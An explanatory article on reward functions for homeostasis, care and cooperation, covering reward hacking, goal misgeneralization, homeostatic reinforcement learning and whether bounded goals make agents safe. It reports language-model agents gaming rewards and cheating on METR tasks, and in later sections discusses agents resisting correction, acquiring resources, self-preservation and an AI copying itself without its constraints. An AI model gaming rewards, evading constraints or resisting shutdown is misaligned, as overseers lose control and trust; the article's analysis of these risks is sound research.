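# Reward functions for care, homeostasis and cooperation, and how they go wrong

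## Reward functions and the ways they can fail

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from a number it receives after each step. The rule that produces this number is the reward function. Most reward functions reward an agent for getting more of something, such as points in a game, distance covered or clicks. A smaller group rewards an agent for keeping a quantity near a target (homeostasis), for the welfare of another being (care), or for a good joint outcome among several agents (cooperation). These reward functions have their own problems, but they also share the problems of reward functions in general, which are easier to see in simple cases.

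### States, actions and return

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At every step the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the world moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The reward function then gives the agent a number. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the state might include its position, its charge and the dirt on the floor. The actions are to move, suck or dock, and the reward might be 1 for each patch of dirt it picks up. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, written π, which gives the probability of each action in each state.

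Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the return, which is the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ (between 0 and 1) for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.35, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10. An agent that maximises return will accept a loss now for a large enough gain soon after. Both the world and the policy can be random, so the return can vary from run to run. Its average is the value of the policy, J(π).

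Standard reinforcement learning theory leaves the choice of rewards to the designer (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025, *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*), and the designer can choose badly.

### What the designer wants, what the reward pays for, what the agent pursues

People often confuse these three things. The owner of the vacuum cleaner wants a clean floor, but the reward function gives reward for dirt entering the bag. Nobody can tell from reading the reward function what the trained machine pursues. According to MacSurfer's *Google's DeepMind asks what it means for AI to fail*, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, drew a similar distinction between an ideal specification (the wish), a design specification (the objective that training optimises) and a revealed specification (the behaviour that results). "Behaviour" is a more cautious term than "goal", because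 an observer can see behaviour but can only infer a goal.

It is easy to draw the wrong conclusion from an agent's score. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, ran language models through small grid-based worlds that keep a hidden score of whether the agent behaves as the designers intended. In a world that tests whether an agent lets itself be switched off, the model Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a near-perfect hidden score, and someone who saw only the scores would call it safe. Its written reasoning showed that it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect, walked onto it, and concluded after the shutdown that it must have picked the item up.

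A fault in the reward function, the measurement that feeds it, or the learning process can make an agent behave differently from what its designers wanted.

A reward function is wrong when it rewards something other than what the designer wants, even if measurement and learning are perfect. The vacuum cleaner gets more reward by emptying its bag onto the carpet and starting again than by leaving a clean floor alone. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) recounts a real case from a boat-racing game, in which the agent circled a small lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) repeats Pan and colleagues' classification of such errors. In a misweighting error, the reward covers the right concerns in the wrong proportions. In an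 ontological error, it substitutes a different quantity for the intended one. In a scope error, it measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time.

Even when a reward function is correct, the reward can be measured wrongly. Everitt and colleagues imagine a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading. They write the true reward in state s as Ṙ(s), and a corruption function C turns it into the observed reward, R̂(s) = C(s, Ṙ(s)). In most states C changes nothing, but in the shower it returns 1 whatever the true reward is. For any true reward and corruption function, they construct a mirror image in which the good states are bad, the bad states are good, and the corruption reverses the swap, so that the observed rewards are identical. Because the agent receives only R̂, it cannot tell whether the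 shower readings are false or whether they are correct and the readings for baking cakes are false. They prove that without some assumption about what corruption can look like, every policy's worst-case shortfall in true reward is at least half that of the worst policy. Overcoming this limit requires outside information, such as a set of states that the designers have checked.

The tomato-watering world, another of the grids that Çağatan and Zhao used, tests for this fault. The true reward depends on how many plants have water, but from one spot they all appear watered. GPT-5-mini scored 13.26 in observed reward but only 3.41 in true reward, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored a poor 5.01 on both. Some of the failure in these worlds may be confusion, since the prompts did not describe the task. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in their boat-race world, its true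 score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, still well short of the 48.42 that the Thinking version reached without being told. When they trained smaller models directly on the observed reward, the gap between observed and true reward grew.

The line between a wrong formula and a bad measurement is not sharp. Everitt and colleagues count the boat race as reward corruption too, because their definition requires only that the true and observed rewards differ. The distinction still matters for repairs, because a new formula won't fix a broken sensor.

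The remaining fault is that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when the reward function is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know in advance. During training, an expert bot in the same environment always took the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order. The agent followed that bot too and accumulated negative reward, even though it could observe its running reward. Following the other bot had earned the same reward in training as visiting the spheres in order, so training could not favour one over the other.

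Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization: in a new setting the agent keeps the skills that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour fits another goal. They do not claim that the agent contains an explicit goal. They distinguish goal misgeneralization from a breakdown in the agent's abilities. When they turned the same agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. That would usually do little harm, whereas competently pursuing the wrong goal did a great deal. Greater skill does not solve the problem, because, as *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out, a planning agent with a biased goal pursues the wrong end more competently when it has a better model of the world. More varied training can help. In another of Shah and colleagues' worlds, agents trained only on short episodes full of monsters kept hoarding shields after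 the monsters had gone, but agents trained on longer episodes did not.

### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

Reward hacking, or gaming, is behaviour that scores well on the given reward but badly on the intended outcome. It is a special case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) quotes the law in Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

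Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. Take two reward functions, the true one and the proxy that the agent actually receives, and write J₁ and J₂ for the values they assign to a policy. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, a change of policy can look like an improvement by one reward and be a loss by the other. Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. Suppose the owner, to keep things simple, pays only for the attic. One policy cleans the attic, the other cleans the bedroom and the kitchen:

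| Policy | Proxy (attic only) | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 0 | 2 |

The two rewards rank the policies in opposite orders, so the pair is hackable. If the owner rewards the attic and bedroom and leaves out only the kitchen, the two rewards never rank policies in opposite orders, because the kitchen can never be worth more than a rewarded room.

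That reassurance holds only if the robot never acts at random. Suppose one policy tosses a coin and cleans the attic on heads, while another always cleans the kitchen. The proxy gives the first policy 0.5 and the second 0, but the true reward gives them 0.5 and 1, so the pair is hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies in the same order or one gives every policy the same value. This means that no proxy that simplifies the true reward is safe under every possible change of policy.

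The theorem is strong because the definition is strict, and Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition may be too strict. It can count a pair of reward functions as hackable because of policies that training would never produce. They note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a test closer to practice. It starts from a base policy, which is some ordinary way of doing the job, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward in the situations that policy meets. Hacking occurs when an agent that optimises the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy did. This test picks out the cases that matter, though its result depends on the choice of base policy, and a weak one is easy to beat.

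Two of their cases come close to care and cooperation. In a simulator of diabetes patients, the true reward was the patient's health, and the proxy gave weight to reducing the cost of insulin. The base policy scored about −73,000 on true reward, while an agent trained on the proxy scored −599,000. In a traffic simulator, where a few self-driving cars shared the road with human drivers, the true aim was short journeys for everyone, and the proxy was average speed. The self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps, which kept motorway traffic flowing and raised the average speed but left the drivers on the ramps at a standstill.

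Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice, with some care. That is harder to maintain now. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, published estimates of how long a software task (in human working time) OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can complete half the time. The estimate is about 11 hours if the model's cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success, and METR reported that neither figure is robust.

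### How homeostasis, care and cooperation differ

A "more is better" objective has no point at which the agent should stop, since another patch of dirt always brings more reward. A homeostatic reward does have one, called the set point. The designer computes the reward from a drive, a number that is zero at the set point and grows with distance from it. Yoshida and colleagues point out that the same food therefore brings a positive reward to a hungry agent and a negative one to an agent already at or past its set point. Because the value of an outcome depends on the agent's internal state, the objective is bounded, meaning that beyond a best attainable level, more is worth nothing or does harm.

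Rewards for care and cooperation also differ from the usual pattern in whose condition counts. A caring reward depends on the state of another being, which the agent must be able to read and is more likely to measure wrongly than its own battery. A cooperative reward depends on what several agents achieve together, and a good total can hide a bad share for one of them, as it did on the on-ramps. Neither kind of reward is inherently bounded. A designer can reward a robot for making a patient ever more comfortable, or a team for ever more output, and more is then still treated as better, though for a different beneficiary. The reward is bounded only if the designer also sets the other being's need, or the team's aim, as a target.

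### A robot on a hospital ward

An invented example combines care, homeostasis and cooperation. A ward robot has a battery with a set point of 70 percent. It looks after a patient whose hydration, on a made-up scale from 0 to 100, also has a set point of 70. Each glass of water raises the patient's hydration by 5. The robot can fetch water, wait, or dock at the ward's only charger, which a second robot also needs.

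Suppose the hospital wants a patient who starts at 50 to end as close to 70 as possible, but gives the robot one point for every glass the patient drinks. Under one policy, the robot brings four glasses and stops, and the patient ends at 70. Under another, it brings ten, and the patient ends at 100. Training will favour the second policy because it earns 10 points rather than 4, even though it misses the target by 30 and the first policy meets it exactly.

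A reward for closeness to 70 removes that error, but other errors are still possible. If the reading comes from a sensor patch on the patient's skin, a splash of water on the patch may bring the reading to 70 while the patient stays at 50. The robot may also fail with an accurate sensor if it trained only in a hot summer, when every patient was below target at every visit. In training, bringing water on every round earned the same reward as bringing it only when the patient needed it, so in winter the robot may keep giving water to a patient who is already at 70, even though each glass lowers its reward.

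Because the robots share a charger, the second robot's interests matter too. If each robot's reward covers only its own battery and its own patient, neither gains anything by leaving the charger early so the other can use it. The hospital might instead reward both for keeping their average charge at 70 percent. Two robots at 70 percent would fully satisfy that reward, but so would one at 100 percent and the other at 40 percent.

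## Homeostatic reward and the mathematics of need

Homeostatic reward comes from drive reduction, a psychological theory that Clark Hull set out in *Principles of Behavior* (1943). Hull proposed that a bodily need, such as a lack of water, produces a drive, and that an animal learns to repeat whatever reduces that drive. The theory dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, but several findings counted against it. Animals eat and drink before they have any detectable deficit. People work for money, which relieves no bodily need by itself. Rats quickly learned to run down an alley for milk they could drink, but not for milk that went straight into their stomachs, although it relieved the same need.

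Physiologists' models of homeostasis worked like a thermostat, in which a deficit triggers a correction, and did not explain how a hungry animal finds its way to a meal. Reinforcement learning explains how an animal could learn the way, but it takes the value of the meal as given, often as one fixed number for hungry and sated animals alike. *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2011) combined the two by computing the reward from the drive and leaving the rest to ordinary learning algorithms. Others had come close, including Hugues Bersini, who punished a learning agent for leaving a safe zone in 1994, and George Konidaris and Andrew Barto, who built a reward from differences in drive in 2006. Keramati and Gutkin added a general formula for the drive and a proof that connects reward to need.

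### Drive and reward

Suppose an agent has N internal variables, such as food, water and temperature. Write hᵢ for the current value of variable i, hᵢ* for its set point, and H for the whole internal state. The drive is

D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + … + |h_N* − h_N|ⁿ)^(1/m)

where n and m are numbers that the modeller chooses. With n = m = 2, the drive is the straight-line distance from the set point. An agent that is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water then has a drive of √(9 + 16) = 5.

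The reward for a step is the fall in drive during that step:

rₜ = Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁

If this agent eats 3 units of food, its drive falls from 5 to 4 and it earns a reward of 1. If it had been hungry but not thirsty, the same food would have reduced its drive from 3 to 0 and earned a reward of 3. Animals show a similar effect. Thirst suppresses their responses for food, and a lack of calcium reduces their appetite for phosphorus. This formula is one of several rules for combining needs.

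Keramati and Gutkin choose n > m > 1, which makes the drive for a single variable grow faster than the deficit. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the square of the deficit. One unit of food gives a reward of 7 when it reduces the deficit from 4 to 3, but 1 when it reduces the deficit from 1 to 0. Another unit at the set point gives −1. The squared drive also makes the agent risk-averse, because four days with a deficit of 1 add up to a drive of 4, whereas a single day with a deficit of 4 produces a drive of 16.

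### Why more reward means less need

Rewarding each fall in drive might seem different from keeping the drive low, since an agent can only earn relief if it has a need to relieve. The algebra shows that, with discounting, the two aims coincide. Write out the return:

G = (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after D₀ appears twice. D₁ appears once with weight −1 and once with weight +γ, which makes −(1−γ) in all. D₂ appears with weights −γ and +γ², which make −γ(1−γ). Collecting the terms gives

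G = D₀ − (1−γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent cannot change its starting drive, D₀, and 1−γ is positive, so it can raise its return only by lowering the discounted sum of its later drives. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) proves this for paths that end at the set point. The same algebra applies to paths that never end, provided the drive stays below some limit.

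The weights on the later drives, 1−γ, γ(1−γ) and so on, add up to 1, so the return is the starting drive, D₀, minus a weighted average of all later drives. The objective is bounded above by D₀, and the agent reaches that maximum only by going to the set point in one step and staying there.

One reviewer of Keramati and Gutkin's 2014 paper objected, in a report *eLife* published with it, that the definition of drive already assumes the result. The objection is fair, since the proof only rearranges a sum and would work for any bounded function D, including one that measures the wrong thing. The proof guarantees that an agent maximising reward will minimise the drive, but the designer still has to make sure the drive matches the need.

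### Discounting and reward shaping

The proof requires γ to be less than 1. If γ = 1, every intermediate drive cancels and the return is just the first drive minus the last. Three invented paths, all starting at a drive of 4 and ending at 0, show the effect:

| Drive at each step | Return, γ = 1 | Return, γ = 0.99 | Return, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 0 | 4 | 3.88 | 2.92 |
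| 4, 9, 9, 9, 0 | 4 | 3.73 | 1.56 |

Without discounting, an agent that goes straight to the set point earns no more total reward than one that first more than doubles its need. Time spent in need doesn't reduce the total as long as relief comes in the end. At γ = 0.99 the paths are ranked correctly, but the differences in reward are small, and noise in training can hide them.

Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals must discount future rewards to stay stable, and propose that this is why they do. Another reviewer found the argument bizarre. An animal whose body temperature reaches 45°C cannot recover, so it could never complete the detour that discounting is meant to prevent, and the uncertainty of the future seems a more plausible reason to discount. The explanation does look weak as an account of evolution, but the warning still applies to people building artificial agents, which may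 well be able to make the detour and recover.

The role of γ also explains how homeostatic reward differs from a similar-looking technique, potential-based reward shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues analysed in 1999. Designers use shaping to speed up learning by adding hints to a reward without changing which policy is best. If the hint is progress in reducing the drive, the shaping term is

Fₜ = Dₜ − γDₜ₊₁

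This reward differs from the homeostatic reward only in the extra γ. In the discounted sum, −γD₁ from the first step cancels +γD₁ from the second, and the same happens at every later step, so the total is D₀ whatever the agent does. The term is therefore harmless when added to another reward, but on its own it gives the agent nothing to optimise.

Yoshida and colleagues note in their review that homeostatic reward is related to shaping, and one line of algebra shows how:

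Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁ = (Dₜ − γDₜ₊₁) − (1−γ)Dₜ₊₁

The homeostatic reward is the sum of a shaping term and a small penalty for the drive that remains. The penalty determines which policy is best, while the shaping term gives the agent immediate feedback on whether its last action helped. At γ = 1 the penalty vanishes, so the agent has no incentive to reduce its drive sooner rather than later.

### Creating needs in order to relieve them

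Small changes to this reward can undo its guarantee. Suppose a designer decides to reward relief but not to punish setbacks, and so replaces every negative reward with zero. Consider a robot at its set point that can run its motors for no purpose, which raises its drive to 4, and then recharge, which brings the drive back to 0. With γ = 0.9, the full reward for this detour is

−4 + 0.9 × 4 = −0.4

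The robot does better by staying where it is and earning 0. With losses clipped to zero, the same detour earns

0 + 0.9 × 4 = +3.6

The trained robot will therefore drain its battery in order to recharge it. Repeating this loop forever earns it a return of about 18.9, while a robot that stays at its set point still earns nothing.

Clipping is an extreme case of underweighting losses. If the designer instead multiplies losses by a factor λ, the loop's total reward is 4 × (0.9 − λ), which is positive whenever λ is less than γ, here 0.9. Counting losses at 80 percent of their size, for example, makes the total positive. The closer γ is to 1, the less underweighting this takes.

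A bonus can also distort the reward, and Keramati and Gutkin use one to model overeating. They add a fixed amount T to the reward for very palatable food, regardless of hunger. With a squared drive and portions of size K, this has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K). In their simulation, an agent that started 50 units below its set point ate ordinary food until it reached the set point and stayed there. With palatable food of the same nutritional value, it settled above the set point. A designer could cause the same problem by giving a robot a bonus of 100 for each successful docking. If each docking adds 5 points of charge, a set point of 70 percent in effect becomes 80. Adding less charge per docking makes the error larger, because the robot collects the bonus more often for the same total charge.

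### The incentive to end an episode

A simpler homeostatic reward is the negative of the agent's current drive at each step, rₜ = −Dₜ₊₁. If the agent runs forever, this ranks policies in the same order as the difference reward, because both depend on the same discounted sum of drives. The two rewards can rank policies differently when the agent is able to end its run, or episode.

Take a robot with a worn battery that can never get its drive below 2. With γ = 0.9, the cost of carrying on is

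2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … = 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20

Suppose the robot can also wreck itself by going down a staircase, which ends the episode, and the designer has assigned the wrecked state a drive of 10. Under the penalty, the robot loses 10 once and nothing afterwards. That is half of what it loses by carrying on, so training favours the staircase.

Under the difference reward, the robot gets 0 for carrying on with a drive of 2 and 2 − 10 = −8 for wrecking itself, so it stays off the stairs. The penalty stops when the episode ends, as if all need had ceased, whereas the difference reward scores the ending as if the last drive had lasted forever. The designer can fix the penalty by making the wreck count for all the steps the robot will miss, which comes to 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100.

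The difference reward has its own weakness here. Suppose a robot is at its set point, but its battery will run down and its drive will then stay at 1 even under the best policy. Carrying on gives a return of −1, but if the robot can switch itself off while its recorded drive is still 0, it gets a higher return of 0. With either reward, the designer has to give the ending a drive that reflects how bad it is.

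### Other ways to define the drive

The drive can also be based on a permitted range rather than a distance. Bersini's agent was punished only when a variable left its range, and in simulation it learned to stay inside. With this tolerance band, the agent doesn't have to correct every small deviation, but it also has no reason to prefer the middle of the band to the edge unless its training includes disturbances that push the variable out.

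The drive can also be defined by how often the agent should be in each state. If p(H) is the desired probability of state H, the drive can be −ln p(H), which is large for states that should be rare. Keramati and Gutkin propose that their drive is equivalent to this quantity, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston calls surprise in his free-energy theory of the brain. Yoshida (2018) derived a reward from a probabilistic theory of this kind and trained agents that learned to eat food and avoid poison, in some cases from visual input.

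The three definitions give the following drives for a battery with a set point of 70 percent, a band of 60 to 80 percent, and desired probabilities that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Charge | Distance | Distance outside the band | −ln p, measured from its minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 5 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 55% | 15 | 5 | 1.125 |
| 40% | 30 | 20 | 4.5 |

The logarithm puts different variables on one scale, and the designer only has to decide how much each may vary. However, the last column subtracts a constant, because −ln p is not usually zero at the set point. This constant cancels in a difference reward but stays in a penalty, where its size depends on the unit of measurement. If charge is measured in percentage points, a robot exactly at its set point receives a penalty of about 3.2 at every step. If charge is measured as a fraction of a full battery,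 the same robot receives a reward of about 1.4 at every step. A change of units can therefore determine whether the robot gains by ending the episode.

The original theory also moves in discrete steps and leaves the internal state unchanged while the agent does nothing, so an agent that has reached its set point can stop acting for good. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, removed both simplifications. Their agent's body uses up its resources all the time, and its reward is the rate at which the drive falls. They prove that the value of a policy is

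V = D + ln(γ) × J

where D is the current drive and J is the discounted total of the drive over the agent's remaining life. Because ln(γ) is negative, maximising V again means minimising J. For γ = 0.9 the factor is about −0.105, close to the −(1−γ) = −0.1 of the discrete version. In continuous time, discounting also depends on how long an action takes, rather than on how many actions the agent has performed.

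### What the theory explains about animals

Hull's theory could not explain anticipation, among other findings. In an experiment that Mansfield and Cunningham published in 1980, rats received a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Their temperature fell well below normal on the first day, but this drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the rats got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal, which suggests that they had learned to warm up in advance.

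Keramati and Gutkin simulated 500 agents that could respond to the cue either by warming up or by doing nothing. The agents learned to warm up because it reduced the later fall in temperature, even though it first moved them away from the set point. Their 2011 paper gives a similar example, in which an animal shivers before going into the cold. Suppose the cold will lower its temperature by 4 units, the drive is the square of the deviation, and γ = 0.9. If the animal does nothing, its return is −0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 16) = −1.44. If it warms up by 2 units first, it is 2 units above the set point and then 2 below, and its return is −0.1 × (4 + 0.9 × 4) = −0.76. Keramati and Gutkin show that when γ is just below 1, it is best to warm up by about half the expected fall.

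This result depends on the shape of the drive. With plain distance instead of its square, doing nothing gives −0.36 and warming up by 2 gives −0.38, so the animal has no reason to prepare. To get an agent to prepare for disturbances of this kind, a designer needs a drive that grows faster than the deviation.

To explain why milk in the stomach does not reward a rat, Keramati and Gutkin assume that the brain computes the reward before digestion, from an estimate of what the food will do, based mainly on its taste and smell. They tested the idea on an experiment from 1969 in which thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water either to the mouth or through a tube into the stomach. Animals that got water by mouth switched to the yellow key and stopped once they had drunk enough. Animals with the tube never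 switched. The simulated agents behaved the same way, but the modellers had set the estimated value of water through the tube to zero, which nearly guarantees this outcome.

The same assumption may explain why animals work for saccharin, which has no calories, since its taste would lead them to overestimate its effect. Keramati and Gutkin point out that their proof holds only if the estimate is right on average. The estimate need not come from taste alone. Yoshida and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which mice learned to prefer fluids that rehydrated the body better.

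In another simulation, Keramati and Gutkin tested whether an agent could avoid dangerous states without first trying them. The agent had a set point of 0, started at 30 and could move one unit up or down at each step. In a million steps it never got further than 40 units from the set point. Among 100,000 agents that ran for 1,500 steps each, the largest deviation was 61. They take this as a possible explanation of how animals avoid fatal states. The result is weak evidence of safety, because a body that dies at a deviation of 35 would not have survived. The limit also appeared when γ was 1, so it probably comes largely from the small, reversible steps and only slightly from the value of stability.

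The reviewer who found the argument about discounting bizarre also complained that the first version of the paper made no specific predictions and that its results seemed to come from tuning free parameters. The published version does make some predictions. With a squared drive and a deficit of 2, for example, a portion of 2 units gives a reward of 4, a portion of 3 gives 3, and a portion of 5 gives −5. Older models multiply portion size by the level of deprivation, so a bigger portion always gives more reward. An experiment with oversized portions could distinguish the two. Keramati and Gutkin also acknowledge that their theory covers only rewards tied to a regulated bodily quantity, which leaves out novelty and company.

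### Deep learning versions

The early simulations used a few internal states and a few actions. A homeostatic agent has to learn what to do for every combination of internal state and surroundings, and a table of values covering them all soon becomes impractical. Two internal variables with ten levels each multiply the number of situations by a hundred. Deep learning avoids the table by training a neural network to generalise from one situation to another.

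Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021), in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, trained agents with continuous control over their movements and compared several homeostatic rewards from earlier work. Rewarding the difference in drive worked best. Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi (2023), in a Japanese conference paper, reached the same conclusion and found that agents learned faster with an attention mechanism that switches behaviour according to the internal state. The difference reward probably works better because its built-in shaping gives the agent more immediate information about which action helped than a plain penalty does, although both lead to the same best policy in an endless run.

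A review by Yoshida and colleagues reports that, by 2024, homeostatic agents could learn from camera-like images combined with other senses while controlling continuous movements. In one set of simulations, agents learned to move their whole bodies without any reward for moving, because they had to reach food to keep their internal state stable. The review also lists a real robot among the successes. It gives no performance figures for any of these systems, and Yoshida led much of the work it describes.

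In the 2021 experiment by Laurencon and colleagues, a continuous-time agent had to find resources in a closed two-dimensional world while managing muscle fatigue and lack of sleep. One neural network learned how the agent's body and surroundings respond to actions, and another learned to estimate the future total of its drive. After training, the estimates were lower near whichever resource the agent lacked, so it had learned where to find what it needed. A follow-up, *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024), used two resources with set points of 1 and 2 and reported that the agent again learned homeostatic behaviour. Both experiments tested only a single agent, with resources in fixed places. The 2021 agent also had an unlimited supply and knew its own drive function from the start.

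## Does a bounded goal make an agent safe?

Some researchers think a homeostatic agent's bounded goal makes it safer, since an agent that only has to keep 100 paperclips in a bin seems to have a reason to stop. Pihlakas (2025) makes this argument most fully in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*.

The argument that a bounded goal makes an agent safe depends on three claims: the agent can reach its target, it gains nothing by going further, and with nothing to gain, it will rest, leave its surroundings alone, and let people give it new targets or switch it off. Pihlakas contrasts this with an agent that adds up several unbounded rewards, which tends to push the most convenient one to extremes and neglect the rest. He considers bounded targets necessary for safety but not sufficient, and lists several unsolved problems. The argument also assumes that training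 produces an agent that respects its targets, and Pihlakas (2024) built a set of tests for this assumption in *From homeostasis to resource sharing*.

The argument works well for a thermostat, which only reacts to the current temperature. It is less convincing for an agent that plans ahead, because it can change the conditions under which it must meet its target later.

### Unreachable and misplaced targets

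An agent with a bounded goal may be unable to reach its target. Suppose the ward robot must keep a patient's hydration at 70, but an illness stops the hydration from rising above 60. With a squared drive, the patient's drive stays at 100, and one more point of hydration would reduce it by 19. Charging a battery that is one point below its own target would reduce the drive by only 1. The robot therefore keeps trying to help the patient, by more and more drastic means, and neglects its other tasks.

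Pihlakas calls a target a "negative utility monster" if it always stays furthest from satisfaction and so takes up all the agent's attention. He proposes triage, in which the agent gives up on some targets. Someone then has to decide when the agent should give up, and a robot that gives up too easily may abandon a patient who is only slow to recover.

Other targets are reachable but wrong. If someone types 90 instead of 70, the robot will bring the patient to 90 and stop. A robot rewarded for every glass would go on to 100, so even a wrong target limits the damage. But it also makes the robot counteract attempts to correct the patient's level. If a nurse cuts back the patient's water and the reading falls to 70, the robot registers a deviation of 20 and brings more water.

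### The value of certainty

An agent that has reached its target can still gain by becoming more certain that it has. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, imagines a highly capable agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to check that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each further check is worth less than the one before, but if checking has no downside for the agent and it has no better option, it will keep checking and acquiring resources for more checks. Bostrom explains in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a reasonable agent never assigns exactly zero probability to having failed.

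A homeostatic agent has to stay at its target as well as reach it, so it also gains by preventing future disturbances. Suppose a robot is at its set point, but at every step there is a 1 percent chance of a disturbance that moves it 10 units away for one step. Its reward is −D, and γ = 0.99. The expected drive at each step is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, so the expected total cost is

0.1 + 0.099 + 0.098 + … = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10

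If the robot can cut the chance of a disturbance to 0.1 percent, the expected cost falls to 1. The protection saves 9, and a robot that maximises its return will pay any price below 9 for it. It would, for example, spend one step 8 units away from its set point in order to install the protection. Further cuts save less:

| Chance of a disturbance per step | Expected total cost | Saving from the latest cut |
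|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | |
| 0.1% | 1 | 9 |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.001% | 0.01 | 0.09 |

If each tenfold cut costs the robot 0.5, it will buy two and stop. If cuts are free, it will never stop.

The table supports part of Pihlakas's argument. All possible protection is worth at most 10 to this robot, whereas an agent rewarded for every paperclip has no such limit. But the robot weighs only the harms that its reward function includes. If its reward does not cover other patients, it can secure its power supply by taking over a circuit that their equipment needs without losing any reward.

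The ceiling also depends on the shape of the drive. With a squared drive, each disturbance counts as a loss of 100 instead of 10, so the first cut prevents a loss of 90. A squared drive made the simulated animal warm up before going into the cold, and here it makes the robot willing to give up ten times as much for protection. Pihlakas's suggested formula also squares the deviations.

Pihlakas replies that the example of the guarded paperclips rests on a misreading of the task. Whoever ordered 100 paperclips probably wants to take them away and use them, so the agent does not need to keep the number at 100 forever. This is a good answer for a task that ends with a delivery, but it does not help with a battery's charge or a patient's hydration, which the robot has to keep near the target for as long as it operates.

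A shorter planning horizon would also weaken the incentive. *Superintelligence 12*, a guide for a reading group on Bostrom's book, lists short time horizons as one possible way to discourage an agent from endlessly acquiring resources. With γ = 0.9 instead of 0.99, the same disturbances lower the robot's total discounted reward by 1, and the first cut restores only 0.9. But the robot would also do less to prepare for problems its designers want it to foresee.

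### Paying for effort

A designer might try to make protection unattractive by subtracting reward for effort. The right amount to subtract depends on the form of the reward. The proof about discounted drives implies that later drives count only 1−γ times as much under the difference reward as under the penalty. All the savings in the table then shrink to a hundredth of their size, and the first cut saves 0.09. If the designer subtracts 0.5 per cut, two cuts are still worthwhile under the penalty, but none are under the difference reward.

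A commenter on Pihlakas's post argued that a capable agent could get round a penalty on effort. In the commenter's example, an AI wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin but finds every thought and action slightly unpleasant. Building a fortress around the bin is too much work for it, but it could easily rent a server and run a copy of itself without the code for laziness. The copy would then work tirelessly on the fortress. The commenter added that giving the AI several goals doesn't prevent this, because the original can attend to its other goals while the copy builds.

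In his reply, Pihlakas rejects the assumption that making the copy has no downside for the original. If building the fortress harms the original agent's other goals, the original should take that harm into account before it starts the copy. A well-made copy would also have several goals of its own, and would stop building once it had better uses for its time. He adds that the law should hold the main agent accountable for whatever its copies do.

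The reply works for any harm that the agent's goals include, but not for harms that the designer forgot. Legal liability changes the agent's behaviour only if the reward includes a penalty for it. Another commenter supported the design for agents with roughly human intelligence and speed that cannot make many copies of themselves. That restriction seems sensible, because it means protection still takes a lot of effort.

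### Staying switched on and in control

An agent with a goal about the future can usually do more to achieve it if it is still running. Bostrom concludes that many agents would have a reason to preserve themselves even if their designers did not make survival a goal in itself.

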